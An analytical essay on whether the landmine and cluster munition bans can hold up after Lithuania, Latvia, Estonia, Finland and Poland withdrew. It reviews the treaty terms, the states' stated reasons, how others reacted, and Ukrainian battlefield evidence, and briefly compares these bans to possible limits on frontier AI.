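# How Durable Are Weapons Bans Once the Weapon Regains Military Value? Landmines, Cluster Munitions and Frontier AI

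## What do the landmine and cluster munition bans forbid, and how was stigma meant to make them hold?

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, completely bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 completely bans cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many small explosives over an area. Most of the world's states belong to the Ottawa Convention, and a smaller majority belongs to the cluster munition treaty. The United States, China and Russia belong to neither.

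Neither treaty has a permanent inspection body or a penalty for a state that breaks it. Supporters of the bans relied instead on stigma, meaning the shame and political damage that come from having or using a weapon, whether or not the law forbids it. This seemed to work for about twenty-five years. But since 2025, five European states have left the Ottawa Convention, one of them, Lithuania, has also left the cluster munition treaty, and Ukraine has declared the mine ban suspended while it fights Russia.

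### The weapons and their victims

Soldiers usually lay anti-personnel mines by hand, but aircraft, rockets, artillery, drones and special vehicles can also scatter them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Armies use them to slow an attacker or to guard ground they have too few troops to watch. A mine stays in place until somebody sets it off, and nobody chooses whether that person is an enemy soldier during the war or a farmer thirty years later.

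The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes mines found on footpaths and in fields, houses and schools. Some residents do not know that the ground is dangerous. Others know and farm it anyway because they have no other land. Mines also keep refugees from going home and take up money that a poor country could spend on schools. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. That total includes other munitions, so it overstates the toll of anti-personnel mines alone.

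Cluster munitions release submunitions over a wide area, where they can hit any civilians present. Some submunitions fail to explode and lie on the ground, where they endanger people much as mines do. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' yearly survey, gives 1,063 recorded casualties for 2025, of which attacks caused 946 and leftover submunitions 117. The proportions reflect heavy use in Ukraine that year. In a country at peace only the leftovers remain, and they can last for generations. Laos, which American aircraft bombed in the 1960s and 1970s, still accounted for most of the cluster-contaminated land that member states released as safe in 2025.

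The legal definitions are narrower than the everyday words, and they determine which weapons an army may keep. UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the UN Mine Action Service's copy of the Ottawa text, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines that a vehicle sets off fall outside the ban, even when they carry a device that explodes if tampered with. Australia also declared its understanding that the ban does not cover munitions that a soldier detonates by command, as recorded in Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database.

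*Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's printed edition of the treaty, defines cluster munitions as conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts smoke, flares and weapons used only for air defence. It also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a feature that deactivates it automatically. The drafters' stated aim was to spare weapons that avoid both wide-area effects and unexploded remains.

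### How campaigners and smaller states got the bans

Before banning landmines, governments tried to limit their use. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty, restricted the use of mines, but only "where feasible". An occasional paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, criticises the protocol for putting the needs of armies ahead of civilian lives. In October 1992, six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They had seen the effects of mines in the countries where they worked and concluded that only a complete ban would solve the problem.

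States tightened the 1980 rules only modestly in May 1996. Those talks ran by consensus, so any government could block a proposal, and the governments that used mines most would not accept a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, got around their opposition. In October 1996 he hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa, and at its close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The states that accepted were mostly small and middle powers that already agreed with one another. They worked closely with the campaigners and kept the negotiations out of the UN's consensus bodies.

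Meanwhile, states could still take the slower route of negotiating at the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent forum in Geneva. The landmine coordinator there found most support for a step-by-step approach that would start with imports and exports. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, doubted that the conference would finish any mine agreement soon, because it also worked by consensus. Almost all the states that the association expected to stay out of the Ottawa treaty were members of the conference and could block an agreement.

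The ban's supporters held their final talks in Oslo in September 1997. The United States took part and proposed late amendments that would have weakened the total ban. The supporters overwhelmingly rejected them, choosing a stricter treaty over a better chance of American membership. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it. By then the campaign for the ban and its coordinator, Jody Williams, had received the Nobel Peace Prize.

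A decade later, supporters of a cluster munition ban copied the method. A group of states met in Oslo and committed to finishing a binding treaty by 2008. They again worked outside the consensus forums and alongside campaigners, this time the Cluster Munition Coalition. They adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and opened it for signature in Oslo on 3 December, eleven years to the day after the Ottawa signing. Much of the wording came directly from the earlier treaty.

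### What members must do

Article 1 is nearly the same in both treaties. Each member state promises "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer it, or to help or encourage anyone else to do these things. Many rules of war make exceptions for military need, and some states have treated a ban on a weapon as void once an enemy used it. "Never under any circumstances" rules out both exceptions, so a member may not lay anti-personnel mines even when it is losing or when the other side has already laid them. States also cannot join with reservations, the opt-outs they attach to many treaties.

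Members also have to get rid of what they have. The deadlines differ, as do the means of looking into a suspected breach:

| | Ottawa Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stocks | Within 4 years, with no provision for an extension | Within 8 years, with extensions of up to 4 years |
| Clear contaminated land | Within 10 years, with extensions of up to 10 | Within 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 |
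| Keep for training | The minimum "absolutely necessary" | The minimum "absolutely necessary" |
| Suspected breach | Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission | Members can suggest ways to clarify or resolve the matter |
| Ratifications needed to start | 40 | 30 |

Both treaties require members to pass the laws needed to enforce the ban, including criminal penalties for individuals who break it on their territory. No comparable penalty exists for a government that orders its army to lay mines.

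### How a state can leave

Article 20 of each treaty sets the same terms for withdrawal. The treaty lasts indefinitely, but every member has the right to leave "in exercising its national sovereignty". It must notify all the other members, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. Estonia gave notice under the Ottawa Convention on 27 June 2025, and its withdrawal took effect on 27 December.

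However, if the departing state is fighting in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. A government that gives notice in peacetime and comes under attack in the fifth month must therefore keep to the ban for the whole war. The drafters evidently wanted to stop members from dropping the promise when it would be hardest to keep.

But the same rule also pushes a state to leave early if it fears an invasion and wants the option of using mines. It must withdraw while it is still at peace or give up that option until the fighting is over. Withdrawing early is easy, because the other members cannot vote on a withdrawal or reject the reasons for it. A state that follows the procedure breaks no rule, so it faces only the consequences that other governments and its own public choose to impose.

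### Shame in place of inspectors

The case for relying on stigma starts with the bans' absolute wording. A rule that allowed mines "where feasible" left every use open to argument, because an army could always claim that its minefield met the condition. Under a total ban, the only question is whether the mine was there, so campaigners can condemn any use without first settling whether it was militarily justified.

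Member states then make the weapon hard to return to by destroying stocks, closing production lines and passing criminal laws. A government that changed its mind would have to buy or build mines again in public view. Over time, officers train without the weapon and planners stop counting on it. Breaking the ban would then require an open reversal that embarrasses the government in front of allies and voters.

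Supporters then hoped that the shame would reach states that had never joined. This mattered because 31 countries, including the three strongest military powers, were still outside the Ottawa Convention in late 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Article 21 of the cluster munition treaty requires members to urge outsiders to join, promote the treaty's norms, and make their "best efforts" to discourage outsiders from using cluster munitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross had a similar ambition, and its booklet on the treaty described a broader norm, under which those who fight can no longer walk away from the long-term consequences of their weapons.

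Alliances with states outside the treaties made the stigma harder to maintain from the beginning. Canada, Australia, Poland and the Czech Republic all declared that taking part in operations with forces that use mines would not count as assisting them. The cluster munition treaty permits such joint operations, although a member still may not use the weapon itself or expressly request its use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. So a state could condemn a weapon and go on fighting beside an ally that used it. That probably kept several NATO countries inside the treaties, but it also weakened the message to Washington.

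Supporters relied on shame partly because verification, or checking whether members keep their commitments, was weak. Members report on themselves once a year. Under the Ottawa Convention, a member that suspects another can send questions through the Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to a meeting of members, which can vote to send up to nine experts. The experts must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay no more than 14 days, and the host can restrict access to protect sensitive equipment. The members can then ask the state to fix the problem, but they have no power to punish it.

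Private groups do much of the checking. Since 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has run a research project, now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, that collects public information on every country. The campaign calls it the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties but says it "is not a technical verification system". Handicap International found that only about half the members of the cluster munition treaty regularly file the required annual update.

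Campaigners believe other states must keep up the stigma. When Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban* deplored the damage to "the global stigma against cluster munitions" and urged the remaining members to denounce the decision strongly. Stigma-based restraint depends on that reaction because it rests mainly on shame, with little verification or punishment behind it. In theory, it should hold as long as a government expects the shame to outweigh the weapon's apparent benefits. That judgment depends on perceived military value, meaning what decision-makers believe a weapon will do for them in war, whether or not the evidence supports that belief.

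### The record up to now

For a long time the results were good. Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor 2026, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Clearance continues elsewhere. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

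The cluster munition record is, if anything, cleaner. Forty-two member states have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and no member has declared stocks left to destroy. Handicap International also notes that nobody has reported or alleged new use by a member state since the treaty was adopted in 2008. Eleven members have finished clearing their land.

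The Ottawa Convention had 166 members in late 2025, before any withdrawal had taken effect, according to Landmine Monitor. Since then five states have left and Lebanon has joined, on 1 November 2026, which brings the total to 162. MAG gives the same total, and so does Verdragenbank's list of 167 states once the five with a date of departure are subtracted. The cluster munition treaty has 112 members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, according to both Handicap International and the treaty's website.

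These numbers made the theory believable, but they would look much the same even without stigma if the bans had mainly attracted states with no pressing need for the weapons. Most of the states that destroyed stocks did so in peacetime, when mines were of little use to them. The 18 countries that still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, all stayed out of the 2008 treaty. Testing whether stigma matters requires looking at members that later came to believe they needed the weapon.

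An agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the training of stronger ones, would also depend largely on stigma if governments had no good way to check on one another. It is unclear whether they would keep to it once they came to see AI as a decisive military advantage, or once a war broke out near their borders.

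## Which states left the bans, and why?

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland made the six withdrawals. All five border Russia and belong to NATO. Lithuania withdrew first, in March 2025, and was the only one of the five to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. All five left the Ottawa Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. They followed the exit procedure in peacetime, so they broke neither treaty.

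### Dates and votes

Lithuania began to consider leaving the cluster munition treaty in 2023, after the United States started supplying the weapons to Ukraine that July, according to Humanity & Inclusion. The government took the question to parliament, the Seimas, a year later. According to Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024), Defence Minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas argued that a country preparing its defence would be very wrong to announce which weapons it would not use. Members voted 103 to 1 to leave, with three abstentions, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania* (2024).

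No state had ever left a humanitarian disarmament treaty, meaning one that bans a weapon because of the suffering it causes. Eritrea had come closest in July 2023, when it announced that it would leave the Ottawa Convention after failing to report on its mine clearance. By October it had taken back its notice. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, recounts the episode in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025).

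The governments moved as a group to leave the mine ban. On 18 March 2025, twelve days after Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions ban took effect, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave, in mid-April, according to the Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. By 20 August all five states had given notice. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

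Sources disagree about the last two dates. According to the UN Secretary-General's notices, Finland deposited its notice of withdrawal on 10 July 2025, so its exit took effect on 10 January 2026 (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Poland deposited its notice on 20 August, so its exit took effect on 20 February (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, swaps the two exit dates.

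| State | Treaty | Approval at home | Notice | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 18 July 2024: 103 for, 1 against, 3 abstentions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Latvia | Ottawa | Mid-April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Ottawa | 8 May 2025: 107 for, 3 abstentions | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | Ottawa | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
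| Finland | Ottawa | 2025, by an "overwhelming" majority | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | By early July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania's vote to leave the mine ban passed with far more than the 85 votes required, a threshold reported by UNITED24 Media. The description of Finland's vote comes from Newser.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Leaving Ottawa*, the three Lithuanian members of parliament who abstained were known for opposing higher defence spending and favouring a softer line towards Russia. Their only argument was that anti-personnel mines do not work, and none of them raised a humanitarian objection. The article is plainly unsympathetic to them, but if its account is right, nobody who withheld support in the Seimas that day appealed to the stigma that was supposed to sustain the ban.

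Humanitarian opposition came mostly from outside parliaments, and it challenged the military case for the weapons as well as citing harm to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, urged Latvia and Lithuania to reconsider, arguing that mines do not stop invasions and go on killing and injuring civilians for generations. Amnesty International had called Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munition treaty "disastrous". Legal officers of the International Committee of the Red Cross disputed the claim that anti-personnel mines have high military value.

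### The reasons they gave

The five governments all point to Russia in the explanations they filed with their notices. But they make several different arguments about Russia, and some explain much better than others why these states left when they did.

The war in Ukraine explains the timing of the withdrawals. Latvia, in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), dated the change to 24 February 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion showed its disregard for other states' borders. Finland wrote that it must be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare". According to Polskie Radio, Polish Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said Poland could not stay in the treaty once its neighbour had begun invading its other neighbours.

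Until then, most of them had given up little by being members. Watts points out that none of the Baltic states or Poland seemed to face a serious threat of land invasion when they joined, and that all had recently entered NATO. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025), in *Security vs. Norms*, write that many Central and Eastern European states also saw the Ottawa Convention as a gateway to NATO and the European Union. By 2022 they had long belonged to both organisations, so they had already gained the political benefit of joining when the military disadvantage suddenly became significant.

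Finland doesn't fit this account as well. It joined the mine ban only in 2012, after seventeen years in the EU and while still outside NATO. It had a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, yet it destroyed more than a million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. That was a real sacrifice, but Finland decided to leave the ban ten years later.

Another argument for leaving was that the treaty did not bind Russia. Poland wrote that its membership put it at "a grave disadvantage", because an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Estonian Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna said his country should not accept limits that its adversary does not observe, in remarks carried by RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Lithuania added that Ukraine's membership had not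 protected it from Russian mines. The Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska similarly argued, as UNN reported, that there would be mines on Polish soil in any war, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

The five states are asking for reciprocity, which the treaty never required. Each of them joined knowing that Russia was not a member. Russia's absence became a reason to leave only when a Russian attack began to look possible, so its absence probably can't explain the withdrawals without the war.

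It also fits the border with Belarus badly. Poland's notice named both Belarus and Russia as threats, but Belarus has belonged to the Ottawa Convention since 2003. Ivanova (2026), writing for the Belarusian forum Minsk Dialogue, reports that Belarus had destroyed all 3.4 million of its anti-personnel mines by April 2017, some of them in joint projects with Lithuania, and has never signalled a wish to leave. Polish planners are presumably worried about Russian troops crossing Belarus, as they did on the way to Kyiv in 2022, and Belarus's membership does not bind those troops.

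The governments also made a direct military case. Lithuania gave the most detailed one in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), arguing that anti-personnel mines, used with other mines and weapons, would restrict an invader's movement and reinforce lines of physical barriers. It also expected them to wear down enemy soldiers psychologically and weaken their discipline. Latvia claimed that other weapons could not replace what mines add. Estonia was more careful. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), it called its exit a "limited and proportionate response" and wrote that it rested on "the assumption" that mines could play a considerable role. All five were acting on perceived military value, which Estonia's wording describes most accurately. None of the notices offered battlefield evidence beyond Russia's extensive use of mines.

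A fourth argument was that states should keep their options open. The four defence ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice", Estonia wanted "the broadest possible flexibility of action", and Latvia did not want to "restrict its scope of action". Kasčiūnas had made the same point about cluster munitions. The idea is that an enemy who cannot rule out a weapon has to plan for it, which helps to deter an attack even if nobody ever lays a mine. This argument does not depend on mines working especially well, so it would apply equally to a ban on any weapon, but the leavers did not take it that far. Lithuania, for example, reaffirmed the Geneva Conventions and the older protocol that limits how armies may use mines.

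The withdrawals were partly a message to other governments. Estonia told the treaty's members that its exit "sends a clear message" from the countries bordering Russia that they would defend themselves by all necessary means (Estonia 2025). Lithuania told the members' meeting that December of extensive consultations with NATO partners (Lithuania 2025). When it left the cluster munition treaty, its officials also complained that the ban made it harder to operate with allies who had the weapon. It is less clear whether any ally asked the five to leave, and the Baltic message seems to have been meant at least as much for Moscow as for allies.

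Lithuania gave two reasons for leaving the cluster munition treaty that do not appear in the notices of withdrawal from the mine ban treaty. It explained in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that it had signed in 2008 hoping its neighbours would follow, but they had not. Apart from Norway, it was the only NATO member bordering Russia that had ratified the treaty. It also argued that newer cluster munitions leave fewer unexploded submunitions behind because they are more precise and have self-destruct features. This argument accepts the ban's purpose but disputes its factual basis. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee, answered that the human cost of these weapons stays the same even as the security situation changes.

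None of the five governments attacked the bans' humanitarian aims. Poland left "with deep regret" and insisted that its values were unchanged. Lithuania promised fences, warning signs, records of mined areas and clearance as soon as active fighting stopped. These assurances suggest that stigma still shaped how governments explained their decisions, although it did not stop them from leaving.

### Leaving together

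*Security over Stigma* (Urbonaitė, 2026), a policy paper from the Institute of International Relations Prague, looks most closely at how one of these governments dealt with the stigma. It draws on interviews with Lithuanian policymakers, military officials and security experts, who said the invasion of Ukraine had changed defence thinking. Officials came to see anti-personnel mines less as a taboo and more as a practical tool that could slow an advance, spare a small army's soldiers and gain time at the start of a war.

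Second, she argues that Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention as part of a coordinated response with Poland, Latvia, Estonia and later Finland, rather than as an isolated rebel. Because they acted together, a step that others could have treated as shameful became a legitimate adjustment to a new threat. On this account, humanitarian norms survive under pressure, but governments reinterpret them and give them a lower priority.

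The timing partly supports her. Four ministers made their recommendation on the same day, and the three Baltic states also gave notice on a single day. They could have acted separately, and acting together left critics with no single country to blame. But a shared threat would also produce similar decisions at similar times, even if nobody cared about blame. Lithuania had also already left the cluster munition treaty on its own, by almost the same majority, so it evidently did not need other countries to join it.

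The interviews are also limited because they come from one country and from people close to the decision, who have an interest in describing it as unavoidable. They can show how people in Vilnius saw the choice, but they cannot establish that foreign governments judged Lithuania less harshly because four other states left with it, which the argument about legitimacy requires.

### Norway stayed

Norway also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and has watched the same war, yet it remains a member of both treaties. When the four defence ministers announced their recommendation, Norway's foreign minister urged them to reconsider and argued that landmines "have no place in modern warfare", according to Watts. *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, also published on the law-of-war site Articles of War, notes that Norway has signalled its continued commitment. A border with Russia, the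 war and Russia's refusal to join were therefore not enough to make a government leave.

Geography is one likely difference. Norway's land border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than six times as long. The Baltic states are small, and an invader could cross them quickly. Norway also has more of its reputation at stake in the bans, because it hosted talks for both and Norwegian People's Aid is among their strongest defenders.

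We cannot tell from one country which of these mattered more. The foreign minister's argument makes the case harder to interpret because it is about military usefulness. A government that believes mines are useless gives up nothing by keeping its promise, so its compliance is weak evidence that stigma can restrain a state that wants the weapon. But decades of leading the campaign may be part of why Norwegian leaders believe mines are useless. If so, stigma had its effect earlier, by lowering the government's estimate of the weapon's military value.

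### What leaving cost

At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which had called the move a "stain" on the country's reputation. The treaty's president expressed deep regret in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania's Deposit of Instrument* (2024). Member states called on Lithuania in September 2024 to reconsider, but it went ahead. The Red Cross committee warned that leaving any humanitarian treaty "tears at the fabric" of the law of war.

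The reaction to the five mine-ban exits was more divided. The treaty's members met in Geneva in the first week of December 2025, a few weeks before the first three exits took effect. Abramson reports that some delegations acknowledged the leavers' security concerns, while others denied that any military use could justify the harm. The treaty's special envoy, Prince Mired Raad Zeid Al-Hussein of Jordan, warned that it risked losing its "teeth". In their final report the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak.

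Countries that still have old minefields had more concrete worries about the exits. DW's *Southeast Asia uneasy as European states quit landmine ban* (2025) describes fears among governments and victims in the region that the exits could encourage new mine use and slow clearance. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, an editor of the Landmine Monitor, said a few states had taken actions that "concretely threaten the continued health of the convention", according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025).

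No measurable penalty followed this criticism. Lithuania continued to help lead an international coalition for demining Ukraine, and it still took part in the Geneva meeting, where it praised the professionalism of the presidency. The best evidence that Lithuania could tolerate the criticism is that, after facing it over cluster munitions, the Seimas voted ten months later to leave a second treaty, this time with nobody voting against. Some harms would be hard to see, such as less influence when Lithuania asks other governments to honour humanitarian law. If its leaders expected such harms, they decided that leaving was worth it.

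Watts argues that the states that withdrew did nothing that called for punishment. States wrote withdrawal clauses into these treaties because security conditions change, he says, and using those clauses is the law of war working as intended. This is a good answer to the charge of illegality but less useful as a defence of the bans, since a ban that members leave when they expect a war restrains them mainly in peacetime.

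As of late 2026, only states that border Russia had left either treaty. No government had followed the five out of the Ottawa Convention or Lithuania out of the cluster munition treaty, although a former British defence secretary had backed a report urging the United Kingdom to leave both. Other members may have stayed because they still feel the stigma, or because they don't expect an invasion.

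### What the five have done since

Finland has published the most detailed plans. In January 2026 its army set out a first phase that uses directed fragmentation charges, which spray fragments in one direction. The army already had these charges and can now use them as mines. Finnish companies would then supply new mines, with the first due in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). Troops would lay mines only in emergency conditions and would train with practice equipment in peacetime.

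By October the plan was more specific, but its timetable had slipped. The Finnish Defence Forces want to buy one million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). That is roughly €100 a mine if the whole sum goes on mines. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. There was no contract yet, and the army was still asking companies whether they were interested. The newspaper's headline described the million as a start.

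The order would roughly replace the mines Finland destroyed under the treaty. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (Overton, 2026), a piece for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the plan for the danger to civilians. The obligation to destroy stocks still causes a delay after a state leaves the treaty. Finland was legally free to make mines from January 2026 but will probably wait about two years for the first new ones. That delay would matter far more in a sudden war than in a long build-up.

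The day before Poland's exit from the Ottawa Convention took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). The mines are part of East Shield, Poland's border defence programme. Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) reported that a deputy defence minister had confirmed that Poland would make both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines at home. Before the exit, Reuters reported, as cited by Common Dreams, that Poland might export anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is still bound by the ban. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland together planned for millions of mines.

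The Ottawa Convention's president, Zambian ambassador Eunice Tembo Luambia, responded to Poland's announcement with a public statement, *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*, but she has no authority over a state that has left.

Lithuania was also preparing to make mines, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Abramson lists Lithuania, Finland and Poland as planning production, but not Estonia or Latvia. So at least three of the five leavers have moved from wanting the option to preparing to acquire the weapon.

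None of the five states that left appears to have laid anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor 2026, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published on 24 November, lists new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen other countries, but not by any of the five (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Finland and Poland have said they would lay mines only in an emergency or under threat, and neither has yet faced one.

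## Did mines and cluster munitions really regain military value?

Minefields worked well in Ukraine, but the public evidence does not show that anti-personnel mines became more useful than they were when most of Europe gave them up. The mines that stopped Ukrainian vehicles in 2023 were mainly anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention allows. The case for cluster munitions is stronger, because American data suggest that they kill far more soldiers per shell than ordinary artillery. But the best-known figures date from the Vietnam War, so the states that banned the weapon in 2008 would already have known about this advantage.

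### What a minefield does

Armies lay minefields mainly to slow an attacker down. Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, describes the method in ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). Mines break up the attacker's formation and push it towards ground where the defender's artillery, tanks and rockets can hit it. Vehicles that stop inside the minefield become easy targets, and soldiers call this fixing the enemy under fire.

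A minefield only works if troops watch it and can shoot into it. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, infiltrators with shovels crossed a 25-metre belt of border mines in about two hours. The government widened the belt to 300 metres and then to 2 kilometres, and people still got through. Saboteurs also dug their way to the Kariba power station because nobody was covering its mines with fire. An army short of soldiers therefore saves fewer of them by laying mines than it might expect.

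Anti-personnel mines traditionally protect the anti-vehicle mines around them. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to go off, so a soldier can walk up to it and lift it by hand. Anti-personnel mines nearby make that dangerous. Finland once held about a million anti-personnel mines, and some 800,000 of them were meant to obstruct clearance by hand, according to the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee (*Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp*, 2025).

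Other equipment can do much of this work. Wire slows people on foot, and drones can find and attack them. The treaty also allows charges that a soldier sets off deliberately, such as the American Claymore, as the Red Cross lawyers Droege and Brehm (2025) point out in *Anti-personnel mines*. When Finland joined the ban, it spent about €300 million on substitutes, including drones, rocket launchers, new anti-vehicle mines and directional charges.

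Even so, the government maintained that some effects of mines could not be fully replaced. Its bill to leave the treaty, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), listed the fear that mines cause, their ability to close off an area for a long time, the way they generally slow the enemy, and the fact that no operator has to trigger them. The last of these distinguishes anti-personnel mines from their lawful alternatives and is also why they continue to kill civilians.

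Leaving the mine ban treaty has so far mostly gained Finland the option of using tripwires, because its army is starting with directional charges that soldiers could already fire by hand. In February 2026, an AFP reporter watched a conscript string a thin wire between two pine trees, with a mine about 20 metres away (Rabechault, 2026, *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines*).

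### What stopped Ukraine in 2023

The best evidence on the military value of minefields comes from Ukraine's counteroffensive. *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, reconstructs two weeks of fighting around the villages of Novodarivka and Rivnopil from participants' accounts, captured Russian documents, satellite images and unpublished video.

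On 4 June, Ukrainian engineers used explosive charges to clear two six-metre-wide lanes through the narrowest part of the minefield north of Novodarivka. Armoured trucks in the first lane got stuck in wet ground, and those behind could not pass. Two Russian tanks then came out of cover and knocked out the column. A second company took the other lane but sped up under fire and drifted off course, and mines disabled all its vehicles. Ukraine lost two companies' worth of equipment in taking the village.

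Russian commanders noticed that their standard 120-metre-deep minefields could be breached quickly. They began aiming for depths of up to 500 metres, well beyond what rapid breaching equipment could clear. They did not have enough mines to do this properly, so they improvised explosives and laid irregular fields, which were harder to map. They also stacked anti-vehicle mines in pairs so that one strike would stop a tank fitted with a dozer blade. Ukrainian units switched to slow, planned attacks and advanced roughly 700 to 1,200 metres every five days.

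This is good evidence that mined defences covered by fire have military value. It is much weaker evidence for anti-personnel mines, because Watling and Reynolds did not measure their effect separately. Some infantry reached Novodarivka on foot after their vehicles were hit, and near Rivnopil soldiers on foot moved round the flank of a Russian position and took it with few losses. Anti-personnel mines may well have slowed the engineers who searched for safe routes on foot, though this is an inference. The lack of such reconnaissance was one of the main limits on Ukraine's advance. This evidence also comes from only one part of the front.

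### The Finnish and Baltic cases

The Finnish committee drew a bolder conclusion from the same offensive, arguing that anti-personnel mines in Ukraine had delayed attacks, steered enemy troops onto bad ground, caused casualties and protected defensive positions. They worked when armies combined them with artillery, drones and counterattacks. The committee also argued that mines are cheap, are simple enough for conscripts to use, and still work when the enemy jams communications.

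The jamming argument is serious because mines don't need a radio link. Watling and Reynolds found that Ukraine usually held back its bomb-dropping drones when Russian jamming was active, because the drones could not get through.

The argument about mass infantry is weaker. The committee emphasised that Russia sends large numbers of foot soldiers forward with little regard for losses, but Blagden found that mines lose much of their value against attackers who accept casualties. Chinese troops in Korea and young Iranian volunteers in the war with Iraq went straight across minefields. Against such an army, mines would probably kill many people without stopping the attack, although the defender might still gain time.

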